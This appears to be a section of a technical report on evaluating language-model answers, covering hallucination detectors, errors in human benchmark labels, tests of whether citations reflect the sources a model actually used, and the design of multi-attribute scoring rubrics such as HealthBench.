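Long summaries with one wrong detail are especially difficult to judge. In the dataset of news articles and summaries several sentences long, decision model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked each summary one sentence at a time. Its strictness hurt it on claims from Wikipedia, where it passed 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for decision model A. Hobbs and Hinson found that GauntletScore often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial missing detail.

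When both decision models were confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. This happened for 20% of claims. An operator could accept these claims without further checks and spend money or human attention on the rest.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports much better results for single claims. Three judges agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that the annotator found unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But the sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had already passed and failed. Judges usually pass far more claims than they fail, so errors among passed claims matter more than this sample suggests. Even with no errors found in about 50 passed claims, the error rate among all passed claims could be as high as 6%.

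GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that another annotator had accepted. According to the paper, this was because GPT-5.2 applied its rule against overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did. Valjakka and colleagues likewise found that a judge's capability alone does not determine how much it over-flags answers.

Detection errors make published hallucination rates hard to interpret. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Newer models may add more unsupported material to their summaries, but a detector that wrongly flags even a few per cent of faithful summaries could account for a large part of a 5.6% rate.

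### Are the human labels right?

All these tests treat the human label as the truth. Zhang, Feng and Zhou questioned this in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026). Most benchmarks assume the minimum rule but contain only one human label for each summary as a whole. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people go by their overall impression and accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

The researchers tested this on four benchmarks, using five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to judge every sentence. They scored each summary by both the minimum (the strict rule) and the mean of its sentence verdicts, then calculated how well each score correlated with the human label. If people follow the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better.

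A wrong verdict on one sentence can change the minimum score more than the mean, so unreliable models could make it look as if people average the sentence scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors the test could tolerate, then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark to check whether the models stayed within that limit. On AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, the limit was 17.5% of sentences, and the models' estimated error rates were 12–16%. On AggreFact-Other, a mixture of answers and other texts, the limit was 32.2% and the estimated rates were 14–29%. The other two benchmarks had no limit below 50%.

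They also looked for individual labeling mistakes. For each benchmark, they reread up to 25 summaries that were labeled "faithful" but contained a sentence that all five models rejected. The table gives the correlations for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and the results of the review.

| Benchmark | Correlation of label with minimum / mean | Models for which the mean did better | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
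|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 / 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 / 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 / 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 / 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors were factual. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but the article said the manager was six games from winning the title. Other errors were text left over from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more football news, which a reader would hardly consider false.

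The share of suspect labels varied widely between datasets. All five models rejected the same sentence in 2% of the summaries labeled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other.

### How strong is the evidence for averaging?

The two benchmarks on which the mean performed best for all five models are the least suitable for testing whether human raters average. Nobody rated the summaries in HaluEval. It treats existing news summaries as faithful and pairs them with unfaithful versions written by ChatGPT, so the result shows that some of the original summaries were faulty and doesn't show whether people average.

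In AggreFact-Other, the software often split the text badly, and 54% of the sentences the researchers labelled were unclear or fragments. The two rules can differ only on texts that contain both supported and unsupported sentences, and only about 4% of the sampled texts did. The result also depends on the statistic. When Zhang and colleagues used the models' probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts and compared only the order of the scores, the minimum did better for four of the five models.

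The evidence from AggreFact-CNN is also uncertain. The researchers state that the models' error rates were below the 17.5% limit even allowing for sampling error, but the intervals in their appendix extend to 22–26%. However, a small difference between the two correlations does not show that the labels are sound. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the correlation for the mean was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

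The manual review is more convincing, although it was small and the researchers did the labelling themselves. Only sentences that the models had rejected needed a label, so the reviewer could tell what the verdict had been. Still, anyone can check the examples against the source, and many are plain mistakes.

The evidence that human labels miss local errors is stronger than the evidence that raters average. For some datasets in these benchmarks, annotators marked individual sentences or phrases, and the creators then applied the strict rule to those marks. If a summary labelled "faithful" in one of these datasets contains an error, an annotator probably overlooked it. Zhang and colleagues also found errors within single sentences that people had labelled faithful. They split sentences from two other datasets into claims and reread 20 cases in which all five models rejected a claim. Nine contained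 real errors, such as a report that a resolution had passed unanimously when the source showed only that it had passed.

### What label errors do to rankings of judges

Developers often rank judges by how well they agree with human labels. If raters overlook an error, a judge that catches it scores lower than one that also overlooks it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the labels come from averaging, a judge that also averages can rank first without checking more strictly.

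Correcting just eight labels in the FACTS test, 2.5% of the total, could reverse the ranking of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. GPT-5 rejected 69 answers that people had rated as grounded, and Gemini rejected 42, so GPT-5 rejected at least 27 that Gemini accepted. If eight of those 27 contained errors that the raters had missed, correcting their labels would lower Gemini's accuracy from 75.9% to 73.4% and raise GPT-5's from 71.6% to 74.1%. Nobody has shown that the FACTS labels contain such mistakes.

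Label errors may also explain part of the low scores on ExpertQA. More than half of the texts in AggreFact-Other come from that dataset, as do several of the confirmed label errors. In one, an answer was labeled "faithful" even though it credited a company that does not appear in its source, so a judge that correctly rejected the answer would have been marked wrong.

A team choosing a judge can reduce labeling errors in its test by rereading, claim by claim, the answers on which the candidate judges disagree. The reviewers should not know which judge gave which verdict. They should also reread some answers that every judge passed, because answers with errors that all the judges and the original raters missed would otherwise stay in the test labeled as good.

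## Does a supporting citation show that the model used the source?

Checking a cited passage can confirm that it supports the statement, but not that the model used it. The model may have answered from memory and then cited a passage that happened to agree.

### Support and influence

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is one of those the model retrieved as context.
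- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Citation faithfulness is therefore stricter than answer faithfulness, which requires only that the sources support the answer. In the researchers' example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and a model answers "Berlin". Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and Document 2 is about the city's nightlife.

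| How the model arrived at "Berlin" | Document cited | Supported? | Faithful citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used Document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It answered from memory, then found a document that agreed | 1 | Yes | No |
| It answered from memory, then found a document containing the word "Berlin" | 2 | No | No |

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and finding a source afterwards. In the middle row, the cited source supports the answer, but the model did not use it to reach that answer. The output is identical to that of the faithful model.

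### Citation precision and recall

The usual scores for citations measure support. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, define them as follows:

- Citation recall = statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support ÷ all statements
- Citation precision = citations that count towards a fully supported statement ÷ all citations

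A citation does not count if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages can support it without that passage. Suppose a statement cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. The citation to passage 2 scores 0 if passage 2 is not enough by itself and passages 4 and 5 are enough without it. Precision therefore penalizes citing too much. A response that cited every page on the internet for each statement would have high recall but low precision, as *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) points out.

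Many citations fail even these tests. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked research reports that language models wrote from web searches. For eleven leading models of early 2026, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them. Allowing more searching lowered this share, which for GPT-5.4 fell from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150.

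Low recall doesn't always mean a model invented its claims. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of those errors were claims its notes did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source named in the notes.

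Citation precision and recall cannot reveal post-rationalization, because they only compare the statement with the cited text. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without seeing any passages, then used a search tool to attach the best match to each statement. No passage could have influenced the answers, yet citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model answered from passages.

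Citations added after an answer is written can score higher than citations the model writes along with the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. On the questions that Gao and colleagues had collected, the most advanced method for adding citations afterwards covered 75% of the reference citations, while the corresponding method for writing them with the answer covered 37%. The result was less clear on a fact-checking dataset, where citations written with the answer were more often correct but covered far fewer of the reference citations. A developer who chose a method by these scores could easily end up with citations that do not record how the model wrote its answer.

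### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for citations that follow wording instead of content:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites one of them for a statement.
2. The tester copies a few words of that statement into a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

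The original test, in 2024, used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the words went into a random document, 57% when they went into a relevant document it had not cited before, and 55% when they went into a document it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the answers that repeated the old statement, about two thirds of the total.

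Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of about 500 questions from each of four datasets, the model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the sequence with the most letters.

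In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

### What the control changed

The model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so:

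Attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with planted words) − P(cites the passage, without them)

The table gives their results on Natural Questions for three places to plant the words. The last row counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, while the other two rows count only citations for the sentence that matches the original statement.

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable rate |
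|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| Taken from a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8% |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original context. Because the model always chose its most likely next word, it would then repeat its first answer, which did not cite the passage for the statement.

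The last row shows why this measurement needs a control. The researchers selected passages that the first answer had cited, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited these passages 79–90% of the time across the four datasets, so planting the words made a citation 10 to 21 percentage points less likely. Without that comparison, the 79–90% rate could be mistaken for strong evidence of post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted statement, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%, although three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

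This artefact may not explain the 55% in the original study, because Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement itself. They also left out answers that did not repeat the statement. Including those answers would lower the 57% to roughly 36–40%, so leaving them out explains only part of the difference between 57% and 14.0%. The studies also used different models, citation formats and rules for choosing the planted words, any of which could account for the rest.

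### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers and one, R-Search, for steps in its search as well, but it did not reward any of them for citing the right passage. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant passages that the first answer had not cited.

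| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did detectably better than the base model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. Rates on RAGTruth were much lower for every model, perhaps because its answers are longer or because its passages come from the wider web instead of Wikipedia. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor summary of a model.

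The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, although they could search repeatedly during training. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, which may mean the format did not suit it. Training on correct answers could still affect citations when the agents search for themselves.

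### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation is good evidence that surface wording affects which passage the model cites. Khan and Bhuyan go further and call roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based datasets, but the test doesn't establish that, because it alters the context after the model has answered. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the passage about Ledger the first time, in which case the original citation was faithful.

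A citation that stays in place also doesn't prove that the source influenced the answer. A model could answer from memory and then choose a source by meaning, in which case planted words would not change its choice. A score of zero on this test would rule out one shallow way of choosing citations, but not post-rationalization in general.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the moved citations could instead be a clumsy way of following the instruction to answer only from the passages, since the altered passage does contain some of the statement's words after planting. The researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so the position of those words may have contributed to the effect.

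Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what causes it to cite a document. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. For a question about the capital of Uganda, an important signal was whether "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer word mattered less than the researchers would expect if citing depended on how the model had produced the answer.

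This fits the planting results, but the evidence comes from one model that was mostly given one document at a time. The irrelevant documents were unrelated sentences of the same form. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would have been a better test of whether the model matches names or reads the fact. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not show that answering and citing are separate processes.

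### Changing the fact instead of the wording

A more direct test of influence is to change the fact in the source. If the model relied on the passage, its answer should change too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, so it had followed them. When the altered passages gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, the model answered 1037, the date in the original passages, but still cited two of the altered passages.

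On one set of factual questions, the share of answers that kept the original value rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these rates were roughly twice as high in an early version of the test because the passages' titles still contained the true date.

How often a model keeps the original date also depends on how believable the new one is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the new one differed by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it differed by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the smaller changes give a better estimate of how often a model ignores its sources.

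Even this test leaves some doubt about where the first answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. Before the change, its memory and the passages agreed, so either could have produced the answer.

Abbas and colleagues also report that models trained to check support could not tell whether an answer came from memory or followed the passages. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a source that agrees with the answer. That argument holds for ordinary passages but not for this experiment, because the altered passages no longer contained the value that the model gave from memory. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result mainly shows that these checkers missed changed numbers.

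Another approach is to remove the cited text. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate how probable the model finds its own statement under different contexts:

- Necessity = log P(statement, given all the context) − log P(statement, given the context without the cited text)
- Sufficiency = log P(statement, given only the cited text) − log P(statement, given all the context)

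High values on both suggest that the cited text mattered. But when the model remembers the fact or another passage repeats it, removing the cited text changes little, even if the model used that text. In the comparison by Abbas and colleagues, necessity separated the two kinds of answer only slightly better than chance. Chuang and colleagues used the sum of the two scores to train a model, which raised its citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9. Citation F1 measures support, so the gain does not show that the citations became more faithful.

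### When an evaluator needs to know

Support is enough when the reader only wants to check a statement against a reliable source. A patient who follows a citation to the clinic's page and finds the opening time there has the evidence they need, regardless of how the model produced its answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about training data in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They argue that question answering and fact-checking need sources that confirm the output, while finding the cause of a model's errors also requires knowing which sources contributed to the output.

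Whether the model used the document matters when someone will act on the belief that it did, as the clinic's staff do when they correct the page. A developer investigating a wrong answer may delete the cited document, which will not help if the error came from the model's memory. A hospital may need to show that advice was based on a patient's own record and not on what is true of most patients.

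For the clinic, the most useful test is to change the opening time on a copy of the page by a plausible amount, including in the title, and see whether the answer changes to match. The planting test would be less useful because it tests which passage the model cites, and the staff care about the answer. An evaluator who cannot rerun the model can't do either test, and should report that the cited sources support the answers without claiming that the model used them.

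## How should a rubric with several attributes be designed?

A rubric lists the attributes to score, such as correctness, faithfulness and citations. It gives the rules for scoring each one and specifies in advance whether and how to combine the scores. Separate scores show where an answer failed, which a single overall score does not. A reader who disputes a result can also look up the rule behind it.

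A rubric is mainly useful for diagnosing what is wrong with an answer, since scoring attributes separately doesn't always bring a judge's scores closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with human raters in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. When GPT-4o judged whether answers followed instructions, its correlation with people (Kendall's τ) was 0.536 for one overall score and 0.464 for separate yes/no questions. On student essays, separate scores agreed better with human raters for one writing task, whose overall instructions were complicated, but not consistently for the other two.

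### General attributes and question-specific criteria

General attributes, such as completeness or relevance, apply to every question, so developers can write them once and compare scores across questions. Question-specific criteria describe what a good answer to one question contains. For example, "States that cancelling late costs £20" leaves the judge much less to decide than "Is the answer complete?"

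*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared general criteria with question-specific ones. It tested whether several Qwen models preferred a physician's answer to a bad one when given no rubric, five general attributes, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or question-specific criteria. The models chose most accurately with the question-specific criteria. With coarser criteria, they often passed both answers, which produced ties. However, the test favours specific criteria because the bad answers came from a model instructed to satisfy the criteria of unrelated questions. General criteria may do better at catching more ordinary mistakes.

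### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores answers against criteria specific to each question. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In the questions they used, the median number of criteria was 12, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

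Each criterion also has a label for one of five general attributes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following. Evaluators can then use the specific criteria to report a score for each attribute.

A grading model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

Score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is falling despite treatment for a bleed. The table paraphrases the criteria.

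| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user in the first two sentences to call for help | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any answer's negative score to 0 before averaging. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that a later version, HealthBench Professional, averages the grades first and limits only the final mean. If a second answer scored 0.68, the two would average 0.34 under the first rule and 0.28 under the second. Under the first rule, a very harmful answer therefore lowers the mean only as much as a useless one.

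*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that each conversation counts equally, no matter how many criteria it has. A 5-point criterion therefore has more influence in a conversation with few points available than in one with many.

The original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, give its macro-F1 as 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

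Matching physicians is a modest standard, since they disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. The test also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share, so it doesn't show how accurately GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual questions.

### Writing the criteria

Yes/no criteria generally leave less room for interpretation than a scale from 1 to 5. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which raters agreed significantly more after researchers split graded questions into yes/no ones. Graded scores are also more sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 judges on four tasks, rewording a request lowered agreement by 0.181 on the task with ordered scores and by at most 0.057 on the others. A scale still suits attributes that come in degrees, such as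 relevance. Several yes/no criteria can also be combined into a graded score. For example, an answer with four of six required facts scores 0.67.

If a rubric uses a scale, each level needs a written description so that judges know what separates a 3 from a 4. But even with descriptions, the numbers themselves can influence the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the descriptions and reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset, agreement with the original scores was more than two percentage points lower than when the judge repeated the original task.

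The open model Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave news summaries the same scores 97.7% of the time when rerun, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both directions, which requires a second run. The judge could instead return the name of a level, such as "partly relevant", and software could convert it to a number, though they did not test this.

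Examples can help if they resemble the task. When Huynh and colleagues added context and three example essays to separate scoring questions, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Its results on instruction following hardly changed (0.464 to 0.471), and there the examples came with different questions from the ones the judge had to answer.

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, told their expert annotators to write criteria that each test a single fact. "Explains how to cancel and what it costs" should be split into two criteria, because an answer that does only one of these has no clear verdict. But splitting too far can make a large omission harder to see. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that judges with a detailed rubric did better on tasks requiring high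 completeness when they assessed the answer as a whole.

Abdoli and colleagues also require that no two criteria penalise the same error. The haemophilia rubric breaks this rule, because an answer that never mentions emergency help misses 10 points and loses another 10. Mentioning it in one sentence at the start would raise the score from −0.12 to 0.68. The overlap does distinguish answers that mention emergency help late, which avoid the penalty but don't earn the reward. A single criterion with three levels would make that distinction explicit.

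A judge should be able to check each criterion from the text it receives. For example, "Names the capital of Canada" should be written as "Names Ottawa as the capital of Canada" so that the judge doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. If several answers are acceptable, the criterion should list them. To score faithfulness, the judge also needs the supplied passages.

The test questions also need to include enough information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would help but leave most disagreements in place.

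Unlike positive criteria such as the TREC facts, negative criteria can penalise a dangerous mistake, but only if someone anticipates it. Abdoli and colleagues' experts wrote their negative criteria after reading each answer, which catches unexpected errors but means two systems are scored against different rubrics. A lenient judge can also fail to apply the penalties. Four of the five judges in that study gave higher scores than the experts on average, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points. For answers based on supplied context, a claim-by-claim faithfulness score reduces the need to predict errors because it penalises any unsupported claim.

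### Experts or models?

Writing specific criteria for every question is slow, so developers often ask a model to do it, but the results can be poor. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasise format and length and to neglect unstated requirements such as safety.

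A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In another study cited by the survey, simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. Each JudgeBench question pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so random guessing would be correct about half the time.

Dhole found that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote criteria much more like the physicians' after seeing the rubrics for similar questions. Rubrics written this way also helped judges choose the better answer. This second result matters because two good rubrics can use different criteria, so similarity to a human rubric doesn't prove quality. The results suggest having experts write a varied starting set, letting a model draft criteria for new questions from it, and asking people to edit the drafts. The TREC assessors saved time with a similar method when they edited model-written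 lists of facts.

### How rewording changes a verdict

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether judges give the same verdict when a criterion changes form but not meaning. They wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional support conversations as a plain requirement, a negated sentence, a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice …") and a rule with an exception. The plain and negated versions meant the same, as did the conditional and exception versions. Six inexpensive models applied the criteria in Korean and English to 60 real conversations and 144 constructed cases.

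The models gave different verdicts on versions with the same meaning in 11–15% of cases. Some of these differences may have been random, because the models didn't always repeat their verdicts on identical requests. Still, the odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception versions as for the plain ones.

One Korean criterion translates as "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but marked the criterion as violated. Checking its explanation for factual mistakes would not have revealed the error.

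The size of the effect depends on the model. With Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its verdicts on the constructed cases between equivalent versions 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 24.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that also used more reasoning, changed its verdict between the plain and negated versions in 3.5% of these cases with Korean criteria and in none with English criteria. Claude wrote all the test materials, which may have helped the Claude models.

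Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively, and this applies to penalties too. "Recommends a double dose" is affirmative even though it carries negative points. "Fails to direct the user to emergency help" is harder for the judge, who has to mark an omission as "met" so that the software subtracts points for it.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite experiment, reversing what a HealthBench criterion required and leaving the answer unchanged. Their judge, the small Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict only 16.8% of the time on answers by Gemma and 32.2% on answers by Llama. The ideal rate may be below 100%, because an answer that doesn't mention rest should fail both "recommends rest" and its reversal, "advises against rest".

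A second test avoided that problem by keeping the criterion the same and comparing an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict differed between the two answers in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another small model wrote the answers, so some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but the rate is low enough to make this judge a poor choice.

Bagaria and colleagues also predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone, without the answer. They see this as a sign of bias, but it could also happen because some criteria are harder to satisfy. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts.

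Rewriting unclear criteria until judges agree doesn't reliably improve a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 (Krippendorff's α, which like kappa corrects for chance), but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. New wording therefore needs testing against human labels, because judges can agree on a wrong interpretation.

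### A rubric for answers from supplied context

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant, "How do I cancel my appointment, and is there a charge?" According to the supplied page, patients can cancel by phone or online, and cancelling less than 24 hours ahead costs £20. The two required facts are a way to cancel and the late charge with its time limit. The rubric below scores six attributes.

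| Attribute | What the judge sees | Scale | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Question, reference answer, model's answer | 1 if it answers at least part of the question and contradicts nothing in the reference; otherwise 0 | "Late cancellation costs £20", with no time limit, scores 1; the omission counts under completeness |
| Completeness | Required facts, model's answer | Facts present ÷ facts required | "Cancel online" covers the first fact, which requires only one method |
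| Faithfulness | All supplied context, model's answer | Supported claims ÷ all claims | "There is no charge if you are ill" is unsupported, even if it is the clinic's policy |
| Citation support | Each statement and the passages it cites | Statements their citations support ÷ all statements | The right charge with a citation to the opening hours fails here but is still faithful |
| Appropriate abstention | Question, context, model's answer, and a human label for which parts the context answers | Yes or no | If the page omits how to cancel, giving the charge and noting the gap is appropriate |
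| Relevance | Question, model's answer | 1: everything helps the reader; 0.5: it answers but adds unneeded material; 0: it does not address the question | A sentence on rebooking scores 1, because many patients who cancel will need it |

The judge sees different evidence for each attribute so that one attribute doesn't affect another's score. For example, withholding the reference answer from the faithfulness judge keeps correctness out of the faithfulness score. The relevance judge doesn't need the page, and seeing it could lead the judge to reward an answer for matching the page instead of addressing the question.

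The rubric also needs a rule for attributes that don't apply. If the page answers neither part of the question and the assistant says so, correctness and completeness should be "not applicable" instead of 0 or 1. If the page has the answer but the assistant declines to give it, completeness should be 0. Reports should also show how often the assistant declined to answer.

One mistake can still affect several attributes. An assistant that gives the late charge as £10 contradicts the reference, omits a required fact and makes an unsupported claim. Each score is accurate by itself, but adding them counts the same mistake three times. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem with simple sums, which give credit for meeting one criterion even when the answer fails another that the first depends on. For instance, good citations have little value in an answer to the wrong question.

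### Profile, weighted sum or threshold

Consider two answers to the patient's question:

- Answer A: "You can cancel by phone or online."
- Answer B: "You can cancel by phone or online. Cancelling less than 24 hours ahead costs £20. There is no charge if you are ill. Refunds take five days."

Answer A is faithful but gives only one of the two required facts. Answer B gives both, but the page supports only two of its four claims. Neither contradicts the reference.

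| | Correctness | Completeness | Faithfulness | Average | Passes if faithfulness must be 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | No |

The averages are equal, but the answers could cause different problems. A patient who reads Answer A may not expect the £20 charge, but they can see that the answer doesn't cover part of their question. A patient who reads Answer B may cancel late because they are ill, and they can't tell from the answer that the exemption might be invented.

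The ranking from a weighted sum depends on the weights. With weights of 0.4 for correctness, 0.2 for completeness and 0.4 for faithfulness, Answer A scores 0.9 and Answer B 0.8. Swapping the weights for completeness and faithfulness puts Answer B ahead. As with weights for single claims, the developer should choose the weights before seeing any scores and check whether reasonable alternatives change the ranking.

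Adding attributes also makes a serious failure count for less in the overall score. If Answer B scored 1 on the other three attributes in the rubric, its equally weighted average would be 0.92, even though half its claims have no support. HealthBench's point system has the same limitation. An answer that earned 40 of 50 positive points but recommended a double dose of warfarin would lose 8 points and still score 0.64.

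A threshold on one attribute prevents high scores on other attributes from making up for a failure. Only Answer A passes a faithfulness threshold of 1, and only Answer B passes a completeness threshold of 1. Applying both thresholds rejects both answers, which may be right if the assistant can try again. But a faithfulness threshold of 1 is the same as the minimum rule, so a single judge error can fail a good answer.

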